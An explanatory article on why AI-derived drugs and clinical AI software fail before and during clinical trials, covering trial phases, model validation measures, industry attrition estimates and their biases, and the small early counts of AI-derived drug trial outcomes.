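# Why clinical AI products fail on the way into clinical trials and inside them

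## What clinical AI products are and what a trial asks of them

Clinical AI products are drugs and software whose development depends on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by people. They come in two main kinds. An AI-derived drug is an ordinary medicine whose biological target, chemical structure or new use researchers chose with substantial help from machine learning, though drug makers disagree about how much help is enough for a drug to count as AI-derived. A clinical AI tool is software that doctors and nurses use to care for patients, such as by reading a scan, estimating a risk or suggesting a treatment. Developers of both kinds usually start from stored data, such as old scans, patient records or gene measurements from tissue samples. Researchers then need clinical trials to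 find out whether a product helps patients, because it can perform very well on stored data and still have no benefit.

### A pill and a mammogram reader

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs and usually kills. Its maker, Insilico Medicine, builds AI software for drug discovery. In *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) describe how they arrived at the drug, then code-named INS018_055. They gave a program called PandaOmics molecular measurements from patients' tissue, maps of known interactions between molecules, and the text of papers, trial records and grant applications. The program returned a ranked list of genes. When they restricted the search to kinases (enzymes that switch other proteins on or off) and filtered for novelty and for how easily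 a small molecule could reach the protein, a kinase called TNIK ranked first.

A second program, Chemistry42, then proposed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, and chemists made and tested the promising ones. The early versions blocked TNIK well enough but barely dissolved, and liver enzymes cleared them too fast. The team kept revising them until it had INS018_055, now called rentosertib, which then had to go through animal studies and human trials like any other pill.

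The software example is Transpara, a program for reading mammograms from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues tested it in MASAI, a Swedish trial reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. ScreenPoint built and checked the program on more than 200,000 examinations from more than ten countries. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer and can mark suspicious spots on the image. It doesn't act on the patient directly, so it can help only by changing what a radiologist does.

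### The three phases of a drug trial

Before a company can give a new molecule to people in the United States, it must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines there, with animal data, details of how it makes the drug and a written plan for the trial. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research for the public, reviewers then have 30 days to let the trial go ahead or impose a clinical hold, for instance because volunteers would face an unreasonable risk. Holds are rare. Companies generally run the three phases that follow in order, though the legal definition in *Phases of an investigation*, from the eCFR (the online code of US federal regulations), allows them to overlap.

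Phase 1 tests a drug's safety. Researchers give increasing doses to a small group, generally 20 to 80 people and often healthy volunteers, but they usually test cancer drugs in patients with the cancer from the start. They watch for side effects and measure what the body does with the drug. One of rentosertib's two Phase 1 trials enrolled 78 healthy people. None of them had scarred lungs, so the trial could not have shown whether the pill helps.

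In Phase 2, researchers give the drug to up to several hundred patients who have the disease and look for signs that it works. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes rentosertib's first Phase 2 trial, which randomly assigned 71 adults with the disease to one of three dosing schedules or to a placebo, an inactive look-alike, for 12 weeks while they stayed on their usual medicines. That leaves about 18 people in each group, enough to detect a common side effect or a very large benefit but not much else. Under the federal definition, Phase 2 is meant to evaluate effectiveness, but the FDA cautions in its guide that Phase 2 studies are too small to show whether a drug will be beneficial, so a good result is a reason to run Phase 3.

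Phase 3 tests whether the drug works better than the alternative in many patients. It takes roughly 300 to 3,000 people and one to four years, and the longer follow-up also reveals rarer side effects. Rentosertib reached this stage in September 2026, and the trial is to compare it with placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The FDA expects adequate data from two large controlled trials before a company applies for approval. Many drugs that enter human trials never win approval, and the share that don't is called attrition.

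The comparison group matters because patients change whether or not a drug works. Under US trial rules, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, the purpose of a trial is to separate the drug's effect from spontaneous change in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. In pulmonary fibrosis, some patients decline quickly and others hold steady for a long time. If researchers gave the pill to twenty patients and their lungs stayed stable, nobody could tell whether the pill was responsible. Researchers therefore choose at random who gets the drug. In a double-blind trial, neither patients nor the research team know who got what, which keeps their expectations from biasing the results, as *The Basics* from the NIH, the US government's medical research agency, explains. Where a standard treatment exists, the comparison group often receives it. The National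 Cancer Institute describes cancer trials that use placebos only when no standard treatment exists, or that add either the placebo or the new drug to standard treatment.

### What a trial of software compares

The three phases come from the rules for drug trials. A software tool has no dose to find or blood level to measure, and its developer can test it on thousands of old scans without risk to anyone. A trial of the tool therefore has to answer something close to the Phase 3 question of whether patients are better off when their doctors use it.

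In MASAI, a computer randomly assigned each woman to one of two groups after a radiographer had taken her mammogram. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI, which is standard practice in Swedish screening. In the other group, Transpara scored each examination first. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists in this group saw every score, and for scores of 8 and above they could also see the marks on the image. The women and the radiographers did not know who was in which group, but the radiologists did, because they could see whether an examination had a score.

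Both groups included radiologists, so the trial compared two ways of organising their work. A disappointing result could have come from the software, the rule about who gets a second reader, or the way radiologists react to a mark on a screen. For this reason, Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) recommend in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* that trial reports state which version of the algorithm the staff used, what skills it required and how people interacted with it.

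Other mammography studies make different comparisons. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and in AI-STREAM, a Korean study, it assisted a single reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, combines these two with MASAI into one average but advises against using it because the three studies addressed different questions. Whether AI works in mammography depends on what it is meant to replace or assist.

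Trial planners also need to choose the outcome carefully. Counting the cancers found at screening is quick, but some of those cancers might never have harmed anyone. MASAI's main outcome was therefore interval cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The trial had a non-inferiority design, so the AI-supported method could pass without being better than double reading at finding cancer. It had to be shown to produce at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading, a margin the planners chose with the saving in radiologists' work in mind.

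### Two meanings of failure

In medicine, a product "fails translation" when it does not get from the laboratory, or from stored data, into patient care. It may never reach a trial, as when a company drops a molecule after animal tests, or when researchers publish a model with an impressive score and nobody tries it on a ward. Or it may enter a trial and fail there, because it harms people or because the patients who get it do no better than those who don't.

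Failures inside trials are fairly well recorded. Public registries list trials with their sponsors, planned size and chosen outcomes, so anyone can count the ones that started and look up what happened to them. Liu and colleagues searched the US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in May 2019 and found 316 trials of AI interventions. These records still need careful reading, because a company may stop a trial when it runs out of money, which doesn't show whether the drug works.

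Nobody keeps a list of the products that never reached a trial, and a company has little reason to announce a molecule it has shelved. Published papers allow a rough count for software. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, cite more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 for predicting the course of covid-19, and observe that very few prediction models are in routine use. They blame small samples, incomplete reporting and the lack of a clear link to a decision a doctor has to make. This is only indirect evidence about trials, because a hospital can adopt a model that no trial has tested, and some of the unused models may have been good.

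The drugs and tools that reach a trial have passed an earlier selection, so their success rate cannot be taken as the success rate of everything developers started.

### How developers score a model before any trial

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 old mammograms and knows which of the women turned out to have cancer. A developer gives a program 8,000 of the images together with the answers. These are the training data, and the program adjusts itself until its predictions closely match the answers. The developer holds back the other 2,000 images as test data and scores the finished program on them. In its glossary of AI terms, the FDA specifies that test data must never be shown to the algorithm during training. The reason is that a program can overfit, which means it fits accidental features of its training examples, such as a smudge on one machine's images, and then does badly on new images.

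Data leakage happens when information from the test data reaches the model during training, which inflates its score. For example, if a woman's 2019 mammogram is in the training data and her 2021 mammogram is in the test data, the model may classify the second one correctly because it was trained on the first.

A baseline is a simple method that a complex model must beat to show it has learned something. Breast cancer is more common in older women, so one baseline is to rank the 2,000 women by age alone. If the program ranks them no better than that, it has learned nothing useful from the images beyond the women's ages. In laboratory prediction, the baseline can be as crude as always guessing the average of the training examples.

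External validation means testing the finished model on patients from a place or time not used to build it. For the mammogram program, that could be a hospital in another country with a different scanner. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, contrast it with internal validation, which uses the same patient population as the model's development. Testing on the 2,000 held-back images is therefore only internal validation. Collins and colleagues criticize papers that call such a random split independent, since both parts come from the same source. The word "validated" is also ambiguous, because machine-learning engineers often use "validation data" for the examples on which they tune a model before the final test. Even an external validation covers only one place and one period, and Collins and colleagues expect performance to vary between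 hospitals and over the years.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags. If 100 women have cancer and the tool flags 80 of them, its sensitivity is 80%. A tool that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%, so sensitivity has to be read together with specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the tool does not flag.

Most tools produce a risk score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which the tool flags a patient. A lower cut-off raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The area under the curve, or AUC, sums up performance across all cut-offs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. For example, if two women with cancer score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a woman with cancer and a woman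 without. The woman at 0.9 outranks all three women without cancer, and the woman at 0.4 outranks two of them, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUC depends only on how the scores rank patients. Halving every predicted risk leaves it unchanged, even though the program would then show a 10% risk for a woman whose actual risk is 20%. The match between predicted and actual risk is called calibration, and Collins and colleagues consider it more likely than the ranking to worsen when a model is used on new patients.

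### What a biological pathway is

The National Human Genome Research Institute's *Biological Pathways Fact Sheet* defines a pathway as a series of actions among molecules in a cell that leads to a product or a change in the cell. In a signalling pathway, a message from outside the cell passes inward from one molecule to the next.

Lung scarring follows a fairly simple chain of events. Damaged lung tissue activates a signalling protein called TGF-β, which attaches to a receptor on the surface of a fibroblast, a cell that makes connective tissue. The receptor then activates two proteins inside the cell, SMAD2 and SMAD3, which travel to the nucleus and turn on a set of genes. These genes turn the fibroblast into a myofibroblast, which produces large amounts of collagen and other structural proteins. These build up into scar tissue, which stiffens the lung and makes it hard for the patient to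 breathe.

If a drug blocks one step in such a chain, the later steps should stop. This works well in chronic myeloid leukaemia, where a single genetic fault produces a defective protein that drives uncontrolled cell growth, and the drug imatinib binds to that protein and stops it. But the National Human Genome Research Institute says that using one drug against one target has not worked for most other cancers, where different mutations can lead to the same disease in different patients.

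Fibrosis, too, is more a network of interacting pathways than a single chain. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a review, explains that TGF-β also makes fibroblasts produce another signalling protein, IL-11, which acts back on the cells that released it and drives the production of scar protein by a separate route. TNIK, the target of rentosertib, takes part in TGF-β signalling but also in several other pathways, including two that *Most Promising Emerging Therapies for Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes, Wnt and NF-κB. Blocking one molecule in a network may have less effect than it would in a single chain, or a different effect.

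To learn which molecule acts on which, biologists perturb cells, meaning they change one thing on purpose and see what follows. Ren and colleagues treated lung cells with TGF-β, then either added their drug or silenced the TNIK gene, and measured proteins further along the signalling chain. Data from stored tissue samples rarely include such experiments. They may show that TNIK and collagen are both high in scarred lungs, but that would be true whether TNIK drives the scarring, the scarring raises TNIK, or some third thing raises both. These datasets also often have far fewer patients than measured genes. A company that picks the wrong molecule at this stage can still make an excellent drug against it, and Ren and colleagues note that such mistakes often end in failure in Phase 2, years later.

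## How many drugs fail in clinical trials, and for what reasons

About nine in ten drugs that enter Phase 1 trials are never approved. The rate has changed over the years, and estimates of the share that succeed range from under 7% to over 20%, mostly because researchers working from similar records count differently. A developer who compares AI-derived drugs with the wrong average can therefore make an ordinary result look impressive.

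### Multiplying the phase rates

Most published estimates are based on the phase success rate, which is the share of candidates in one trial phase that move on to the next. Multiplying the rates for all the phases gives the likelihood of approval, the chance that a drug entering Phase 1 will eventually reach the market.

A widely used example is BIO's *Clinical Development Success Rates 2006-2015* (2016). BIO is the trade association of the biotechnology industry, and it drew on Biomedtracker, a commercial database that follows drugs through press releases, investor calls and medical meetings. The data cover 7,455 development programmes at 1,103 companies. A programme entered the count for a phase only when its sponsor either moved the drug forward or suspended it. In Phase 1, 63.2% moved forward. In Phase 2 only 30.7% did. Of the drugs in Phase 3, 58.1% went on to an application to the FDA,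 which eventually approved 85.3% of the applications. The likelihood of approval was therefore:

0.632 × 0.307 × 0.581 × 0.853 = 0.096, or 9.6%

At these rates, if 1,000 drugs entered Phase 1, about 632 would reach Phase 2, 194 would reach Phase 3, 113 would go to the FDA and 96 would be approved. Phase 2 would stop 438 drugs, more than any other stage, and Phase 3 would stop only 81. BIO says Phase 2 stops so many because it is the first stage that deliberately tests whether a drug works, and because companies must then decide whether to pay for Phase 3.

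The group of a thousand drugs is hypothetical. The four rates come from different drugs in the same ten years, and many of those that finished Phase 3 in 2007 had entered Phase 1 before the dataset begins. Life expectancy is calculated the same way, by combining this year's death rates for people of every age into the life of one imaginary person. The method also depends on companies announcing their failures. BIO warns that larger companies may not report a failed Phase 1 programme, which would make the 63.2% Phase 1 success rate too high.

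The likelihood of approval varied widely between diseases. It was 26.1% for blood disorder drugs and 5.1% for cancer drugs. Cancer drugs made up almost a third of the data, and excluding them raises the overall figure to 11.9%. The odds were much better for drugs that reached Phase 3. About half of them were approved (0.581 × 0.853), as were about two-thirds of the respiratory drugs, though the respiratory figure rests on only 45 programmes that finished Phase 3. Rentosertib is a respiratory drug that has already reached Phase 3, so its approval would be weak evidence that AI picks better drugs.

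### Following each programme to its end

Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, used records of 21,143 compounds tested between January 2000 and October 2015. They wrote a program to reconstruct each development path, meaning one company's attempt to develop one drug for one disease. They then calculated the proportion of paths beginning in Phase 1 that ended in approval, to avoid multiplying the success rates of individual phases.

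Gaps in trial databases can make success rates look lower than they are. Suppose four drugs enter Phase 1 and two reach Phase 3, but the database has no record of the Phase 2 trial for one of those two. Multiplying the recorded success rates for each phase suggests that 25% of the drugs reached Phase 3, because only one drug in four appears to move from Phase 1 to Phase 2, and that drug moves on to Phase 3. Following each drug gives the correct figure of 50%, because the drug with the missing record must have got through Phase 2 to reach Phase 3.

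The choice of method also made a big difference on the real data, where following each path gave an overall success rate of 13.8% and multiplying phase rates gave 6.9%.

Wong and colleagues regard the higher figure as more accurate, but it is also biased. They could fill a gap in a drug's record only if the drug appeared in a later phase. Drugs that failed in an unrecorded Phase 1 trial never did, so filling the gaps adds successes to the count but no failures. They also counted the few drugs that skipped Phase 2 as having passed it.

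### What unfinished programmes do to recent years

Many drugs are still in trials when a dataset ends, and researchers usually leave them out because their outcomes are unknown. This causes a problem because successes become visible sooner than failures. A drug counts as a Phase 1 success on the day its Phase 2 trial starts, but a company that gives up on a drug often doesn't announce it, so researchers have to infer the failure after a period without news. Wong and colleagues waited 360 days after the end of a Phase 1 trial, 540 days after Phase 2 and 900 days after Phase 3 before inferring failure.

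The newest success rates come out too high because successes are counted sooner than failures. If 100 programmes finish Phase 1 in the spring of 2015 and 40 of them will eventually move on, 25 might have started Phase 2 by the end of October. The other 75 have been inactive for less than 360 days, so they count as unfinished and are left out of the calculation. The measured success rate is then 100%, when the true rate is 40%. The real effect is much smaller because the same window also contains older programmes. It is probably a large part of why the 2015 rate for cancer drugs was 8.3%, up from 2.5% in 2014 and 1.7% in 2012. Wong and colleagues caution that all their 2015 rates are very likely too high.

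Over a long period, leaving out unfinished programmes can also make success look rarer than it is. A drug can fail in Phase 1 within a couple of years but typically needs six years or more of trials to reach approval, so the paths that have ended by any given date include too many early failures. This probably helps explain why the three phase rates that Wong and colleagues found by following paths multiply to about 23%, well above the 13.8% they got by counting paths from start to finish. The 13.8% figure therefore has both an upward and a downward bias, and it is hard to say which is larger.

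### Whether success has become rarer

To measure changes over time, Wong and colleagues went back to multiplying the success rates of each phase, since following whole paths doesn't work in short windows. Overall success fell from 11.2% in 2005 to 5.2% in 2013 and then began to recover. Smietana, Siatkowski and Møller, in *Trends in clinical success rates*, found a similar dip. In their data, the chance of getting from Phase 1 to launch fell from 16.4% in 1996–1999 to 7.5% in 2008–2011, then rose to 11.6% in 2012–2014.

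Wong and colleagues offer two explanations for the recovery. One is the arrival at that time of immunotherapy drugs such as nivolumab, which received five approvals in eleven months. The other is that more trials were choosing patients by a biomarker, a measurable sign, such as a tumour mutation, that a person is likely to respond.

The recovery doesn't show up in Biomedtracker's later figures. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) traces successive estimates from that database, which Chancellor's employer, Citeline, sells. The likelihood of approval was 10.4% in the first estimate, published in 2014, then 9.6%, then 7.9% for 2011–2020, and 6.7% for 2014–2023. Each estimate covers about ten years and overlaps with the one before, so averaging could hide a brief upturn, but a lasting one should have stopped the decline.

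The latest success rates are 47.3% for Phase 1, 28.0% for Phase 2, 55.0% for Phase 3 and 91.8% for the FDA's review. Most of the decline since BIO's figures for 2006–2015 is in Phase 1. If the Phase 1 rate had stayed at 63.2% and the other rates had still changed, the overall rate would have been 8.9%, not 6.7%. Chancellor thinks companies have moved away from using Phase 1 mainly as a safety check in healthy volunteers, and now increasingly enrol patients, look for early signs of benefit and drop the drugs that don't show any. This lowers their Phase 1 success rate but saves them a lot of money.

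Catching weak drugs sooner can't be the whole explanation, because the surviving drugs should then do better in Phases 2 and 3, and they have done slightly worse. Chancellor suggests that the easier drug targets have been used up and that new drugs have to compete with more existing ones. He also points to the growing share of cancer drugs in the industry's portfolio, which have a 4.7% likelihood of approval. IQVIA (2026), another company that sells data to drug makers, reports that industry-wide success rates held steady in 2025 while development times grew longer.

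*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) looks further back, using 60 attrition estimates from 1963 to 2017, drawn from 25 studies found by searching the medical literature. Average attrition was 89.7% in the 1960s, 80.8% in the 1970s, 79.5% in the 1980s, 88.1% in the 1990s, 90.7% in the 2000s and 90.8% in the 2010s. Filipova and colleagues describe this as half a century with little improvement, which is fair if the 1960s are compared with the 2010s. But the success rate fell by more than half between the 1980s and the 2010s, from about 20% to about 9%.

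The early figures are less reliable. Many came from surveys of companies, often covering fewer than a hundred drugs, and the highest and lowest estimates in the collection (98.2% for American companies in 1963–1966 and 68.8% for foreign ones in 1983–1986) come from a single publication. The later figures come from large databases, but several studies cover the same years and probably the same drugs, so their agreement about recent decades is partly the same evidence counted several times. Filipova and colleagues gave each estimate equal weight, whether it covered 58 compounds or 21,143.

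### Why the estimates differ

Apart from method and period, estimates of the success rate differ most in what counts as one attempt. Companies often test the same drug against several diseases, especially in cancer. If a drug goes into trials for ten kinds of tumour and wins approval for one, its success rate is 10% when each disease counts separately and 100% when the drug counts once. When Wong and colleagues counted only the lead indication, the main disease for which a company is developing a drug, the overall success rate rose from 13.8% to 21.6%, and the rate for cancer drugs rose from 3.4% to 11.4%.

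| Source | Period | How the count works | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIO | 2006–2015 | Phase rates multiplied, all diseases | 9.6% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | Phase rates multiplied, all diseases | 6.9% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | Each path followed, all diseases | 13.8% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | Each path followed, lead disease only | 21.6% |
| Smietana and colleagues | 2012–2014 | Lead disease only | 11.6% |
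| Chancellor | 2014–2023 | Phase rates multiplied, all diseases | 6.7% |
| Filipova and colleagues | 2010–2017 | Average of published estimates | 9.2% |

Success rates also depend on which companies are studied. A recent analysis of 18 leading drug makers, cited by Filipova and colleagues, found a rate of 14.3% for 2006–2022, well above the industry-wide figures for similar years.

If a start-up reported that 15% of its drugs reached the market, that would be more than double Chancellor's average and well below the lead-disease figure from Wong and colleagues. Judging whether 15% was good would require an average for the same kinds of disease over the same years, counted in the same way and with the same wait before treating a programme with no news as a failure.

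### The reasons companies report

The attrition figures include drugs that failed for any reason. Filipova and colleagues found 17 publications with 36 sets of data on why drugs failed. They classed a reason as biological if the drug didn't work, harmed people, or behaved badly in the body, for instance because the gut hardly absorbed it. All other reasons were non-biological, including money, company strategy, and reasons listed as "other" or never disclosed. On average, biological reasons accounted for about 77% of failures and non-biological ones for 23.5%. The total slightly exceeds 100%, probably because some drugs failed for more than one reason.

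The 77% average is probably too low because drugs that failed for undisclosed reasons were counted as non-biological failures, and some of them must have failed for biological reasons. The average is also rough because the biological share ranged from 52% in one dataset to 100% in others, and a dataset of eight failed drugs counted as much as one of 503.

*From vivarium to NAM-centred laboratory* gives the usual breakdown of clinical failures as 40–50% for lack of efficacy, about 30% for toxicity, 10–15% for poor drug-like properties and about 10% for commercial or strategic reasons. In Hwang and colleagues' 2016 study of late-stage failures, 57% were due to lack of efficacy, 17% to safety problems and 22% to commercial reasons. The shares vary with the phase, but in both breakdowns the most common reason is that the drug didn't help patients enough.

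Tables of why drugs fail use "lack of efficacy" for several different problems. If a pill that blocks a protein in scarred lungs does no better than placebo, the protein may not drive the scarring in people. Or it may drive the scarring, but the dose was too low to block it, the patients were too ill to benefit, or the trial was too short for a difference to appear. Better target selection, the purpose of programs like PandaOmics, could prevent only the first of these problems.

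### The dispute over what the 77% means

In their summary, Filipova and colleagues present the 77% as highlighting the limits of the animal tests that come before human trials. The NAMs in the paper's title are "new approach methodologies", alternatives to animal testing such as human tissue grown on chips and computer models.

Several authors belong to groups that oppose animal experiments, including Doctors Against Animal Experiments and the European Coalition to End Animal Experiments, and others work for companies that sell alternatives. They disclose these affiliations. They also registered their protocol before collecting data and had two people extract the numbers independently. They counted undisclosed reasons as non-biological, which worked against their own case.

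Groenen then wrote to the journal, and Filipova, Fox and colleagues replied in September in *Six decades of evidence* (2026). According to the reply, Groenen's main objection is that the study confuses where a drug failed with why it failed. The failure shows up in a biological measurement, but Groenen thinks people's decisions usually cause it. A company may have chosen a target without enough evidence that it matters in the disease, or picked the wrong patients, dose or outcome for the trial. On this view, replacing mice with human cells would not solve much by itself, because researchers still wouldn't know which mechanism matters in patients.

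In their reply, Filipova and colleagues say they counted the reasons other studies reported and did not try to trace each failure to its cause. They agree that development decisions matter, but argue that Groenen's sources don't show that such decisions explain most efficacy failures. This is a reasonable defence of the count, but it weakens the support for the conclusion about animals. If the 77% is only a tally of reported reasons, it can't show how many failures better laboratory tests would have prevented, and it fits Groenen's explanation as well as theirs.

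Trials that select patients by biomarker provide some evidence for Groenen's side. Wong and colleagues found that cancer programmes using this kind of selection had an overall success rate of 10.7%, against 1.6% for those that didn't. A company can select patients this way only if it already understands something about how its drug works, so part of the gap probably reflects better-understood drugs rather than better-chosen patients. Either way, the advantage comes from knowing which patients have the fault that the drug corrects.

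Groenen also proposes an economic explanation, in which the failure rate settles at a steady level despite technical improvements because companies learn to stop weak drugs early, regulators ask for more, and the diseases that remain are harder to treat. The best example comes from Kola and Landis, who reported that failures due to a drug's behaviour in the body, such as poor absorption, fell from about 40% of failures in 1991 to under 10% in 2000. Groenen thinks drugs that would once have failed for poor absorption now last long enough to fail for another reason. Filipova and colleagues answer that Kola and Landis raised this only as a possibility. They add that economics may affect when a company gives up on a drug but doesn't explain why safety and efficacy are the main reasons for failure in all 36 datasets.

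Average attrition was 88.1% in the 1990s and 90.7% in the 2000s, which suggests that Groenen may be right about this example. Solving most of one large problem did not lower the overall failure rate, though too much else changed in those years to be sure why. The result is still a warning for AI chemistry, because Insilico's work to make INS018_055 dissolve better and last longer in the body addressed a kind of fault that had already become a minor cause of failure.

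### When the stated reason is business

Epistemic AI (2026), a company that makes AI software for studying clinical trials, announced an analysis of terminated Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials that seems to contradict the 77% figure. In the analysis, published in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in 2025, strategic business decisions were the leading reason for stopping.

Counting only terminated trials makes business reasons for failure look more common, partly because it leaves out many of the clearest efficacy failures. A terminated trial is one that stopped early. A trial that runs to its planned end and finds no benefit counts as completed, even though the drug has failed. Wong and colleagues found that 81.1% of Phase 2 trials and 84.9% of Phase 3 trials reach completion. Far fewer drugs than that move on to the next phase, so many failures must come after a completed trial.

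The stated reason can also be true but leave out that the drug didn't work well enough. Suppose a company is halfway through a Phase 2 trial and the early results show a small benefit, while a competitor already sells a drug with a larger one. The company stops the trial and announces that it is focusing on other priorities. That is accurate, but the company would have continued if the drug had worked better. Chancellor counts a lack of market potential among the leading causes of discontinuation and notes that in cancer, where many companies pursue similar ideas, only the most distinctive drugs have good commercial prospects. A drug's prospects depend heavily on how well it works, so whether a failure is called commercial or efficacy-related is often a matter of wording.

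Researchers can add to the problem when they classify drugs that companies have stopped reporting on. *Clinical Trial Risk in Hepatitis C* counts a drug as a medical failure if it had serious safety problems or missed the main goal of its trial, and as a commercial failure if the trial registry and press releases show no further development for two years or more. Under that rule, a drug that didn't work counts as a commercial failure if its maker never published the result.

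Companies sometimes do stop developing a drug for the business reasons they give. *The 5% Problem*, a 2026 review of the debate over animal testing, lists shortage of funds, manufacturing difficulties and poor trial design among the reasons a treatment may never be approved. Small companies are especially vulnerable because one failed fundraising round can end several programmes at once. A company's announcement that it has shelved an AI-derived drug for strategic reasons is therefore poor evidence for or against the drug, because only the trial results can show whether it was helping patients.

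## How AI-derived drugs have fared so far: the counts

Most claims about how AI-derived drugs do in trials go back to one small analysis, which Jayatunga and colleagues published in *Drug Discovery Today* in 2024. They found that 21 of the 24 such drugs that had finished Phase 1 by the end of 2023 had succeeded, as had four of the ten that had finished Phase 2. Enthusiasts cite these 34 results as evidence that AI makes better drugs, while sceptics cite them as evidence that it makes no difference at the stage where most drugs fail.

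### How drugs got into the first count

Jayatunga and colleagues screened more than 100 "AI-native" firms, meaning firms that built their business on AI, and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015, according to Lopes, Coletti and colleagues (2025) in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. The count excludes compounds that large drug makers found with machine learning in their own laboratories, but includes vaccines and existing drugs for which software had suggested a new use. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, reports that 67 of the 75 were still in trials in 2023. Fewer than a third of the compounds had finished Phase 1, so the success rates describe only the ones furthest along.

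Lopes and colleagues report the successes without defining success. In BIO's industry figures, a drug succeeds in Phase 1 only if its sponsor moves it into Phase 2. A looser rule would count any drug that proved safe enough. DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder designed with software from the British company Exscientia, would count as a success only under the looser rule. Niazi (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, notes that its developers dropped it after Phase 1 despite a favourable safety profile. If three of the 21 successes were like this, the Phase 1 success rate under BIO's rule would be 75%, not 87.5%.

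### What 24 results and ten results can show

A success rate from a handful of drugs is partly luck. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit reasonably well with the observed one. The simplest textbook formula works badly on small samples, and for 21 successes out of 24 its upper limit is above 100%. Wilson's method avoids this. If p is the observed rate, n the number of drugs and z = 1.96, the interval is:

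(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For four successes out of ten, the interval is 42.8% plus or minus 26 points. The table compares both intervals with three historical rates. The last column uses Wong and colleagues' method, which follows each drug from phase to phase.

| Phase | AI-derived drugs | 95% interval | Chancellor, 2014–2023 | BIO, 2006–2015 | Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015 |
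|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (87.5%) | 69–96% | 47.3% | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 17–69% | 28.0% | 30.7% | 58.3% |

In Phase 1, all three historical rates lie below the interval. If the true rate were BIO's 63.2%, 21 or more of 24 drugs would succeed less than 1% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation. The result is fragile, though, because with 18 successes instead of 21, the interval would be 55–88%, which includes BIO's rate.

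The Phase 2 interval includes every historical rate in the table. It is consistent with AI-derived drugs succeeding much less often than average or more than twice as often, and it excludes only extremes, such as a true success rate of 80%. If the true rate were 30.7%, four or more successes out of ten would still occur more than a third of the time. Both calculations treat the drugs as independent. Several may have come from the same company and software, which would make the real uncertainty wider.

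### In line with which history?

Jayatunga and colleagues described the 40% as comparable to historical averages. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports a more favorable conclusion from PitchBook, a company that sells data on private investment. PitchBook used a historical rate of 29%, so the same result, four successes among ten drugs, was better than the industry average. Compared with the 58.3% from Wong and colleagues, which is probably too high, AI-derived drugs did worse than usual. Ten results are too few to show which of the three conclusions is right.

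PitchBook went on to predict that a drug's overall chance of approval might rise from about 8% to 18%. The higher figure is easy to reproduce by combining the AI-derived rates for Phases 1 and 2 with Chancellor's latest rates for Phase 3 and FDA review:

0.875 × 0.40 × 0.55 × 0.918 = 0.177, or 17.7%

Chancellor's rates for all four stages give an overall success rate of 6.7%. Replacing only the Phase 1 rate with the one for AI-derived drugs raises that to 12.4%. The rest of the forecast gain comes from the Phase 2 rate, which is based on ten drugs. Across the interval for that rate, the overall success rate ranges from about 7% to 30%. The forecast also assumes that AI-derived drugs will do as well as others in Phase 3, and none of the 34 results can be used to check this.

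### Reasons to distrust the Phase 1 rate

Luck is the easiest problem to measure. The others are harder, and most of them flatter the AI-derived drugs.

*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, another review, notes that a substantial share of the outcomes came from company disclosures, not independent registries. A young company that is raising money has good reason to publicise a clean Phase 1 trial and keep quiet about a bad one. Ten unreported failures among the 75 compounds would lower the Phase 1 rate to 62%, roughly BIO's average. BIO's data have a similar gap, but nobody knows whether it is the same size.

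AI-native companies have also tended to choose well-known targets. Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, explain that this lowers the biological risk regardless of how the molecule was designed. If earlier drugs have shown that blocking a protein is safe in people, a new drug against it starts with an advantage. The proper comparison would be with conventional drugs against equally familiar targets, but the historical averages mix familiar and unfamiliar ones. Repurposed drugs have an even bigger advantage, because earlier trials have usually established a safe dose.

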